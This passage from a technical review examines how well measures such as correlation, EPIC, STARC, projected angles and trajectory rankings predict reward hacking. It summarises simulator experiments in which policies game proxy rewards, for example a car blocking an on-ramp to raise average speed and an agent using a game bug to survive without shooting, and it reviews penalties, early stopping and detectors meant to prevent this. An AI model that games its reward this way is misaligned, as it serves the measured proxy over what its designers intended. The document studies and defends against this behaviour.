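where $\|R\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared true rewards. This bound is loose. No two policies can differ in return by more than $2\|R\|_2$, so the bound is informative only if $D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$ is below $1/(8K)$. Even with perfect coverage, where $K=1$, that requires a $\rho$ above 0.97, and with $K=10$ it requires 0.9997.

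Poor coverage caused a serious failure in an experiment in the same paper, in which an agent had to move around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers designed a reward called Mirage that equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way point, where it gives more reward than the goal does. They compared Mirage with rewards learned from data, including one fitted to reward labels.

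| Reward | EPIC distance, random behaviour | EPIC distance, expert behaviour | EPIC distance, mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. When coverage came from random or expert behaviour, Mirage appeared to be the best of the three rewards, with correlations of 0.9994 and almost exactly 1 respectively. Only the mixture showed that Mirage was flawed, because the agent sometimes followed the expert around the wall and then wandered. $r$ has the same weakness with rare exploits. EPIC lets designers choose broader coverage, but that coverage must still include the place where the proxy fails.

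### Measuring regret relative to what is at stake

The size of the true reward is a poor scale for judging regret if the policy can't affect most of that reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue for comparing regret with the difference in true return between the best and worst policies instead. They prove that EPIC gives no bound on regret relative to this difference.

The earlier example of prompt offsets shows why. Answers again have a quality of $1$ or $-1$, and prompts have an offset of $+10$ or $-10$. But now the model answers a stream of prompts that its answers don't affect. With $\gamma=0.9$ and uniform coverage, the distances are as follows.

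| True reward | Proxy reward | Result of optimising the proxy | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Offset plus quality | Best possible | 0.67 | 0 |
| Offset plus quality | Offset minus quality | Worst possible | 0.11 | 2 |
| The same, with offsets of ±1,000 | The same, with offsets of ±1,000 | Worst possible | 0.001 | 2 |

The EPIC formula moves the offset from the current prompt to the next one but doesn't remove it, because the formula doesn't account for how the environment determines the next state. A large offset can therefore hide complete agreement or complete disagreement about quality. EPIC's bound still holds in the bottom row only because $\|R\|_2$ grows as fast as the distance shrinks.

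STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", is a family of distances with three steps. It converts each reward to a standard form that also removes any variation between next states that averages out, rescales the result, and measures the distance between the two. One standard form uses the value $V^\pi(s)$, the discounted reward that some fixed policy $\pi$ expects from state $s$ onwards:

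$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi(S')-V^\pi(s)\big]$$

This is how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. In the prompt example, if the policy answers well half the time, only the quality remains, 1 or −1. This extends the earlier subtraction of each prompt's average to tasks with many steps. The table's distances use this form and Euclidean length, so they range from 0 to 2.

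Skalse and colleagues prove two properties for every STARC distance $d$. It is *sound*, meaning that in a given environment there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the proxy ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J(\pi_1,R)-J(\pi_2,R)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi,R)-\min_\pi J(\pi,R)\big)\,d(R,\tilde R)$$

It is also *complete*, meaning that some pair of policies has a loss of at least another constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any two measures with both properties agree up to constant factors. The distance is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies identically, so STARC is in effect a graded version of unhackability. Unlike the guarantee based on $r$, this one covers all policies, including those that do things the reference policy never does.

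They also tested how well such distances predict regret in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the STARC distance above. Changing how STARC measured length raised the correlation to 0.87.

The distance is harder to compute in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They got 0.90 for a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping, though the actual distance is zero, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates ranked the test rewards in the expected order, which is useful for choosing between candidates, but errors this large make the regret bound unusable. Sampling also requires a true reward that someone can evaluate on transitions from across the whole environment.

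### Angles and early stopping

Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between the two rewards after projecting both onto the changes in visit frequency that policies can produce. This measure belongs to the STARC family. Unlike the angle whose cosine is $r$, it weights all states and actions equally. In the three-action example, the angle whose cosine is $r$ is 43 degrees, but the projected angle is 131 degrees however rare C is.

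Their account of Goodhart's law relies on the fact that the set of possible occupancy measures is a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction in it. If training starts inside the polytope and increases the proxy return as steeply as possible, the policy first moves straight along the proxy's direction. This raises the true return as long as the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face, which may lower the true return.

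The earlier example with sound, off-topic and padded answers follows this pattern. The projected angle is 65 degrees, and the path from an even mixture of answers has two straight parts.

| Point on the path | Sound | Off-topic | Padded | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Off-topic answers reach zero | 40% | 0% | 60% | 2.60 | 2.20 |
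| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first the policy replaces off-topic answers, mostly with padded ones but also with sound ones. Once no off-topic answers are left, it can raise the proxy reward only by replacing sound answers with padded ones.

Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's own direction, so every part of it gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the part before. Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. If the true reward is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, training should stop before the first part of the path on which

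$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\;\|\tilde R\|,$$

where $\|\tilde R\|$ is the length of the projected proxy. This is the earlier 90-degree condition with equal weights. As long as the ratio is above the threshold, no true reward within $\theta$ can fall. Below it, at least one would. Among the policies on the path, the one at the stopping point has the best worst-case true return. In the example, the threshold is 1.96, and the two parts of the path gain 2.16 and 0.71 per unit of distance. Training therefore stops when the off-topic answers are gone, exactly where the true reward peaks.

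They also derive a training objective for finding the policy with the best worst-case true reward among all policies, instead of only those along one path. The objective is the part of the occupancy measure parallel to the proxy minus $\tan\theta$ times the size of the perpendicular part. The objective of Liu and colleagues has the same form, but it measures both parts from the reference policy and weights them by that policy's visit frequencies.

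Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the rise and fall is by drawing random pairs of rewards in generated grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, trees and random environments. They blended each pair in different proportions to make proxies at various angles from the true reward. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true return dropped from a peak as optimisation became stronger. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often proxies written by designers fail. It also includes drops that leave the policy better than where it started.

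When given the correct angle, early stopping prevented every drop in true reward, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. This is because the rule stops training once any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. In the example, if the proxy had been exactly right but the designers knew only that the angle was at most 65 degrees, they would have stopped at a reward of 2.60 instead of 3. The losses were smaller at small angles, where early stopping is also least necessary.

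The method depends on a valid upper bound for the angle $\theta$. If the bound is too low, early stopping may do no better than unrestricted optimisation. Estimating $\theta$ requires evaluating the true reward across the environment, including on behaviour that ordinary use wouldn't produce.

The account also assumes that training roughly follows the steepest path, and which path is steepest depends on how the training method measures distance. For the wordy language model from earlier, steepest ascent would first raise the average true reward from 2.75 to 2.83. Training with a KL penalty would lower it from the start, because $r$ is −0.31. For a model that already strongly favours some answers, $r$ can therefore be a better predictor of the first step of KL-penalised training than the projected angle.

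### Agreement with a ranking of trajectories

All the measures so far require numerical true rewards or an assumption about them. People often find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by a reward function's returns. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

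$$\sigma_{\mathrm{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1.

In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. They add a fourth option, a trip with a 10% chance of crashing, which has an expected return of 4. The reward function ranks this risky trip above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6=0.67$. Including a gamble is useful because a ranking of outcomes that are certain to happen can't show whether the penalty for crashing is large enough. Under this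 reward function, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked until the chance of a crash reaches one in six.

Shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the two options in every compared pair start from the same distribution of states. The coefficient doesn't depend on how often each option occurs. If someone ranks A, B and C from the three-action example, the proxy orders one pair the same way and two pairs the opposite way, so the coefficient is −0.33, however rare C is. If they leave C out, it is 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend a varied set of trajectories, which they generate by partly training agents on different rewards. In their test environment, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those from 1,200.

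Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tested the coefficient in a small grid world where an agent had to find food and water. They repeatedly chose which of two reward functions better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings. Their reported mental workload, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the plot added. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it was probably more consistent than a real person's would be.

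In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners had the harder task of setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, using one researcher's preferences between pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. Participants also reported a 30% lower workload with the coefficient. The difference in landings was statistically significant ($p=0.042$), but it is based on very few people. The mean and standard error for the five participants without the coefficient imply that about one of them wrote a reward that worked nearly every time, while the other four wrote rewards that almost never worked.

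Participants who had the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also built a smooth version of it for training reward models directly. In three simulated control tasks, models trained this way did as well as or better than models trained with the usual loss for preference data. But a high coefficient on the comparisons used to train a model is not independent evidence that the model is good. Designers would need new comparisons, ideally including behaviour from the policy trained on that model.

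The table sets these measures beside the correlation $r$.

| Measure | Distribution or policies used | Sensitivity to rare cases | Guarantee | Data required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation $r$ | Reference policy's occupancy measure | Low, because frequency sets the weight | Lower bound on true reward, given the distance from the reference policy | True rewards for a sample of reference behaviour |
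| Unhackability | Every policy in a chosen set | Complete, because one reversed pair is enough | More proxy reward never means less true reward | Both rewards' rankings of the whole set |
| EPIC | A chosen coverage distribution | Depends on coverage | Upper bound on regret, relative to the size of the reward | True rewards for sampled transitions, including unusual ones |
| STARC | All policies and transitions in the environment | High | Upper and lower bounds on worst-case relative regret, up to constants | True rewards across the environment, and samples of its transitions |
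| Projected angle | All occupancy measures, with equal weights | High | A stopping point before any true reward within the angle falls | An upper bound on the angle, and occupancy measures during training |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A chosen set of trajectories | None for cases left out; equal weight for those included | None for the trained policy | A person's ranking, possibly of only a dozen trajectories |

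## Experiments in simulated environments

In a simulator, researchers can write both the proxy and the true reward, train a policy on the proxy alone, and then score it by the true reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this for nine proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* and measured the correlation between the two rewards for four of them. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed their definition two years later.

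### Nine proxies in four simulators

The simulators model road traffic, the COVID-19 pandemic, blood glucose in a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues gave some proxies the right terms with the wrong weights. Other proxies replaced or omitted a term, and one measured traffic on only part of the road. For each proxy, they trained policy networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

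| Simulator | True reward favours | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, smooth driving | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Short commutes, smooth driving | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Short commutes, smooth driving | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
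| Traffic | Short commutes, smooth driving | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Gives health too little weight | No | – |
| Pandemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points and smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Points | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | No | – |
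| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine tasks, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some network size. This isn't quite reward hacking under Definition 4.2, because the comparison is with smaller networks rather than a reference policy.

The average-speed proxy produced the on-ramp case described earlier. The policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars and observes the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Only the larger networks learned to stop on the ramp, which raises average speed because the highway cars greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp.

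An example with invented numbers shows how average speed, the proxy, can improve while the average commute, the true objective, gets worse. Suppose 20 cars each have a kilometre to travel, and all of them average 20 metres per second if the ramp car merges. If it stops instead, the other 19 travel at 22 metres per second, and average speed rises from 20 to 20.9. Each of the 19 saves about 4.5 seconds, for a total of 86 seconds, so the average commute gets longer once the stopped car has lost more than 86 seconds. The stopped car's delay keeps growing as it waits, but its effect on average speed stays the same.

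Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this change. A rise in proxy reward isn't a reliable warning either. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic policy finer control over acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

In the pandemic simulator, the larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but restrictions without visible illness are politically damaging, and the proxy didn't measure this damage. The shooting penalty in Riverraid was harmless because larger networks flew better and survived longer, and longer flights earn more points. However, some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level, where it survives without shooting.

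The number of harmful proxies depends partly on what the researchers vary. The Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement was harmless when they varied network size, but when they trained one network for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

### How the correlations compared with the outcomes

Pan and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy. They did this for the version of the network that had the highest proxy reward during training, and for one from the first 1% of training, which their appendix calls randomly initialised. They plotted the results.

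According to the main text, hacking occurred even though the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation in most cases. This is compatible with the results in the appendix, where a highly correlated pair showed no hacking and the one negatively correlated pair showed the most.

Four cases are too few to establish that pattern. Even if correlation and severity were unrelated, there would be a one in twelve chance that the highest correlation went with the least hacking and the lowest with the most. The individual correlations are also imprecise. If each run counts as one observation, a measured correlation of 0.5 from 30 runs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73.

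The negatively correlated pair was average speed and commute time, from the on-ramp case. Laidlaw and colleagues use nearly the same pair as their leading example of a *positively* correlated proxy. They measured the correlation over single state-action pairs from a policy that imitates human driving. Pan and colleagues measured it over whole runs of networks that were either almost untrained or already optimised for the proxy. An untrained network probably often leaves cars standing on the ramp, so its runs would already include the situation in which the rewards disagree.

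The choice of reward terms may also contribute. According to Liu and colleagues, who reuse the simulator, the proxy is a weighted sum of speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, and the true reward is the same except that commute time replaces speed. The shared terms raise the correlation whether or not speed is a good substitute for commute time.

In the networks that Pan and colleagues had trained on the proxy, the correlation was lower than in the early networks but still high. The proxy and true rewards can therefore still rise and fall together across a policy's runs after its true reward has dropped. A likely reason is that both rewards depend on conditions the policy doesn't control. A fast-spreading outbreak, for example, lowers both. Tracking the correlation during training could therefore miss reward hacking.

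### Before and after optimisation

Laidlaw and colleagues used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and added the gridworld with the tomato-watering robot. The proxy reward in the gridworld is flawed because all the tomatoes look watered when the robot stands in a sprinkler. The reference policy for the pandemic simulator imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used.

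In every simulator, the two rewards were positively correlated under the reference policy. The researchers then trained a policy on the proxy alone. This policy usually found states and actions with high proxy reward and low true reward that the reference policy was very unlikely to reach, and the correlation no longer held. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose values in thousands.

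| Simulator | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Proxy with the best chi-squared penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

All four policies in the third column are reward hacking by Definition 4.2, but to different degrees. In traffic, the loss is about 41 times the gain that training on the true reward would have brought, compared with 1.3 times in the gridworld.

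Penalizing the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures prevented hacking in every environment. In the traffic and glucose environments, it achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic environment it achieved only 16%, probably because policies much better than the reference policy behave very differently from it. In the gridworld, the penalized policy outperformed the one trained on the true reward, which evidently wasn't the best possible policy.

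In the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two rewards used by Pan and colleagues, who had trained on health risk and counted the cost of treatment as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained on cost and counted health as the true reward. For a given reference policy, the swap leaves $r$ unchanged because correlation is symmetric, but the trained policies behave very differently. A policy trained on health risk protects the patient at a higher cost, while one trained on cost saves money by giving too little insulin.

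The pandemic simulator is a realistic case of severe reward hacking despite an almost perfect correlation between the proxy and true rewards. Its true reward is the proxy minus a political cost. Liu and colleagues report an average of −12.01 for *both* rewards under the reference policy, so this policy must have incurred almost no political cost. The two rewards were therefore almost identical under this policy, and $r$ must have been close to 1. Training on the proxy alone still more than doubled the losses.

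At $r=1$, Theorem 5.1 sets the penalty to zero, but training without a penalty failed here. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which excludes policies that do things the reference policy never does. Still, designers who measured $r$ and followed the formula would have had no protection against this failure.

Penalties on action probabilities did not clearly improve on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators at any strength. Pan and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to detect harmful policies by comparing each policy's actions with a trusted policy's. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random harmful policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector that averaged the difference in actions over a run scored 53% in the on-ramp case and 45% in the pandemic. One that used the range of differences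 within a run scored 71% and 88%, which suggests that a few unusual moments matter more than the average.

### How strong should the penalty be?

The results in the table are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by comparing true rewards. Liu and colleagues object that designers can't do this in practice because they don't have the true reward during training. The objection is fair, because the experiments show that a good penalty strength exists but not that designers could find it without the true reward.

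The results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty, which Theorem 5.1 sets at $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ standard deviations of the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0.01 to 1 standard deviations, and 0.2 was best in all four simulators. The formula gives that strength for $r=0.98$. At a strength of 0.05, which corresponds to $r=0.999$, the median true reward in traffic was −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as with no penalty. In glucose it was −93.3 thousand, also below the reference policy. If designers had relied on the formula, overestimating $r$ by about 0.02 would have brought back hacking in both simulators.

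Liu and colleagues trained a policy on the exact worst case for each value of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and picked the one with the best worst-case return. The worst-case returns below are scaled so that the reference policy scores zero and the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 under that policy. The true rewards are on their original scale, with glucose in thousands.

| Simulator | Chosen $r$ | True reward: reference policy | True reward: chi-squared penalty | True reward: exact worst case | Worst case: chi-squared penalty | Worst case: exact worst case |
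|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Gridworld | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Their method improved the worst case in every simulator. On the actual true reward, it did better in the pandemic and slightly better in glucose, but the chi-squared penalty did better in traffic and the gridworld. In the pandemic, the policy with the chi-squared penalty was hacking, although the penalty had worked there in the original experiments. (Traffic rewards aren't comparable between the two papers, because the reference policy scores −2,280 in one and −1,004 in the other.)

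All the worst-case scores in the table are negative, while keeping the reference policy would guarantee a score of zero. So training did not find the best policy by its own criterion, and the assumed correlation doesn't guarantee that any of these policies beats the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues got positive guarantees by assuming more about the true reward. One variant of their method assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. If the true reward has the same features as the proxy, the resulting policies have worst cases of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When the researchers used the features of the actual true reward instead, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee therefore depends on a complete list of the features that matter, and the pandemic proxy fails because its list is incomplete.

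### Behaviour that the reference policy never shows

The worst cases above leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visits, since $r$ puts no limit on how bad those could be. Liu and colleagues find them with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and also supplies the frequency ratios for the penalty. They argue that the original experiments trained it too briefly. In traffic, the policy from the original method spent about 0.04% of its time in states and actions the reference policy never visits. Training the discriminator for longer roughly halved that share, and also training on the exact worst case reduced it to zero. The extra training raised the total time in the glucose simulator from about 7 hours to 37.

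In the gridworld, where visits could be counted directly, unfamiliar states made up 0.025% of visits with the original method, 0.003% with a better-trained discriminator and 0.001% with the exact worst-case objective. In familiar states, however, the original objective with the better discriminator had a slightly better worst-case reward than the exact worst-case objective (−1.09 against −1.37). The exact worst-case objective is safer only if the reward in unfamiliar states could be below about −13,500 on the normalised scale.

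The discriminator found no unvisited behaviour in the pandemic and glucose simulators. Liu and colleagues suspect that it missed some, and their pandemic results support this. The policy trained with the chi-squared penalty averaged −10.61 on the proxy reward and −12.84 on the true reward, and the difference of 2.23 is the political cost it incurred. The reference policy incurred practically none, so the trained policy must have reached situations that the reference policy almost never did.

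### Choosing r in practice

The chosen values of $r$ come from tuning, not measurement, and mainly reflect how a particular training method behaves. In the pandemic simulator, the search gave 0.7, although the measured correlation must be close to 1. For the same four simulators, the best strengths of the chi-squared penalty all correspond to $r = 0.98$.

The search also shows how much depends on this setting.

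| Simulator | Values of $r$ at which the trained policy beat the reference policy |
|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Gridworld | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Glucose | 0.7 to 0.9 |

No single value of $r$ works in all four simulators. In 23 of the 36 combinations, the trained policy did worse than the reference policy. This happened in every simulator at $r=0.1$, which should be the most cautious setting. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low $r$ to excessive caution. But the most cautious policy possible is the reference policy itself, and three of the four training runs started from it, so errors in the estimated visit frequencies or in the optimisation seem a more likely cause.

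Picking $r$ by the worst-case return has another weakness. For a policy that has gained proxy reward, assuming a higher $r$ rules out the most damaging true rewards, so the worst case looks better even though the policy is the same. For example, the traffic policy trained at $r=0.3$ has a worst case of −2,795 under an assumed $r$ of 0.1 and −22 under 0.9. In the gridworld, the worst case over familiar states was better at $r=0.2$ than at the chosen 0.4, but the policy trained at 0.4 visited unfamiliar states least and had the highest true reward.

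In an appendix on choosing $r$, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to do it. They suggest three approaches:

- **Start with a moderate value.** They recommend about 0.3 to 0.4, based on traffic and the gridworld. In their pandemic and glucose simulators, those values produced policies well below the reference policy.
- **Estimate $r$ from a labelled sample.** Designers would score some of the reference policy's behaviour by the true reward, compute a confidence interval and use its lower end. With 100 independent samples and an estimate of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.79. Steps from the same run aren't independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger. In the pandemic simulator, an accurate estimate would have been close to 1 and would have given false reassurance.
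- **Minimise regret over all values of $r$.** For each $r$, one compares the policy's worst case with the best worst case that any policy could achieve, then trains to make the largest shortfall as small as possible. They leave this for future work.

Estimating $r$ from a sample is the only one of the three that uses evidence about the true reward. It is worth doing, but it needs a separate check on behaviour outside the sample.

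### Repairing the proxy

Designers can use people's preferences to correct a proxy reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that learns a correction and adds it to the original proxy. In each round, the researchers train a policy on the current proxy and show people pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy. People say which run they prefer, and the researchers update the correction to fit those answers before the next round.

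Many corrections could fit a small number of answers, so the training favours small, specific corrections. The method is designed to leave both runs' rewards unchanged if the original proxy ranks the pair correctly, and to lower only the worse run's reward if the ranking is wrong. This suits proxies that give too much reward to a few kinds of behaviour, such as blocking an on-ramp. The preference for small corrections fades over the rounds so that larger errors can still be corrected.

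The researchers tested the method in the same four simulators, with some weaker reference policies. The gridworld policy, for example, waters only some of the tomatoes. After two corrections, the method outperformed every alternative in three simulators and matched the best one in traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from preferences alone and training on the original proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The final policies beat the reference policy in all four simulators. The method also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

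They also prove that once the trained policy stops changing, the corrected proxy is no longer hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The proof assumes that people judge each run, without error, by how much true reward its actions give up compared with the best actions. It also assumes that people have compared every run of the trained policy with every run of the reference policy, and that the corrected proxy agrees with all their judgments. The trained policy is optimal for the corrected proxy, so by that proxy its runs give up nothing and are at least as good as the reference policy's. Because the proxy agrees with people's judgments, the trained policy's runs are also at least as good by the true reward.

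This guarantee doesn't involve $r$. It works because people judge the trained policy's own behaviour, but its assumptions are strong. In the experiments, a computer generated the preferences from the true reward with some random error, and each result averages only three runs. In the glucose simulator, much longer training on the repaired proxy lowered the true reward again, so some exploitable errors probably remained.

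### Varying the correlation on purpose

These studies reuse a few simulators, mostly ones where researchers already expected hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues kept three simulators in which an earlier proxy had reduced the true reward and left out Riverraid, where larger networks did no harm. They also tuned the training settings so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. These choices are reasonable for testing a remedy, but they mean that finding hacking in every simulator is not evidence of how often correlated proxies fail. The nine original tasks, in which four proxies did no harm as networks grew, are better evidence, though still a small sample of deliberately faulty proxies.

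To test whether $r$ predicts hacking, researchers would have to vary $r$ while keeping the true reward, the reference policy and the amount of training fixed. None of the experiments above does this. Liu and colleagues come closest. In one evaluation, they keep the trained policies fixed and sample up to 1,000 possible true rewards at each level of correlation. As $r$ falls, the policies' average rewards become more alike and the variation between possible true rewards grows. However, all these policies had been trained to resist hacking, so the result doesn't show what happens when training simply maximises proxies of different quality.

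*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) comes closer to a direct test, with a study of 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. In controlled experiments, the reward's density and its alignment with the true objective strongly affected how often hacking occurred (a standardised difference of 1.24). This supports the idea that proxy quality affects the rate of hacking, but designers can't use a difference in frequency to predict how much true reward they would lose at a particular $r$. The study's automated detectors had a precision of 78%, so about one in five of the cases they flagged was a false alarm.

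A full test would also have to lower $r$ in several ways, because errors that the policy can't influence reduce $r$ without doing harm. Conversely, hacking can disappear while $r$ barely changes. In the pandemic simulator, researchers could gradually add the missing political cost to the proxy until it equals the true reward. Hacking would stop at some point, but $r$ would stay close to 1 throughout, because the reference policy incurs almost no political cost.

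## Experiments with reward models for language models

Unlike researchers working in a simulator, developers of language models can't score every response by the true reward. They usually choose between reward models using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of prompts and responses in which the better responses are labelled. Like $r$, a benchmark score measures agreement before any optimisation. Developers want to know whether the score predicts how good a language model trained with that reward model will be.

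*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists this kind of prediction among the criteria for a good benchmark, but it is hard to achieve. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how three benchmarks rank reward models with how those models rank by the results they produce. The best benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with results from best-of-$n$ selection and 0.37 with results from PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). The other two reached at most 0.14. All these coefficients are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that only six reward models were ranked. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these results can't show whether any of the benchmarks is useful. Earlier studies tested more reward models and found stronger relationships, but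 mostly for best-of-$n$ selection.

### How agreement is scored

The usual benchmark score is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that the reward model puts in the same order as the labels. A rank correlation compares the reward model's ordering of a longer list with the labels' ordering. If the true reward is a number, one can also compute its Pearson correlation with the reward model's score. Numerical human scores are expensive, so researchers often treat the scores of a large reward model, called the *gold model*, as the true reward.

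If the proxy and true rewards of responses to a prompt are jointly normal, each measure determines the others. With $\theta$ as the angle whose cosine is $r$,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}=1-\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}$$

| $r$ | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman rank correlation | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.68 | 0.49 |
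| 0.9 | 86% | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The last column matters when the proxy is the true reward plus independent normal noise. The true reward then rises by $r^2$ for every unit that selection adds to the proxy reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses this model to relate accuracy to overoptimisation. Selection with a 75% accurate reward model would raise the true reward by about half as much as the proxy reward.

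Without the normal assumption, accuracy and $r$ can differ widely. In the three-action example, $r$ is 0.73, which would correspond to an accuracy of 76% under normality, but the proxy orders 96% of the differing pairs correctly. A misranked pair lowers accuracy by the same amount however large the error is, so accuracy is even less sensitive than $r$ to a rare disaster. However, accuracy is unaffected by differences between prompts. In the earlier example with prompt offsets, $r$ was only 0.10 but accuracy is 100%, and accuracy is the better guide to the effect of optimisation there.

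Benchmarks also usually take their responses from many different models, whereas $r$ describes the responses of one reference policy.

### Proxy and gold scores as optimisation proceeds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the gold-model design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

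They describe the gold score's change as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and confirmed it with $n$ up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start of optimization, where its slope would be infinite.

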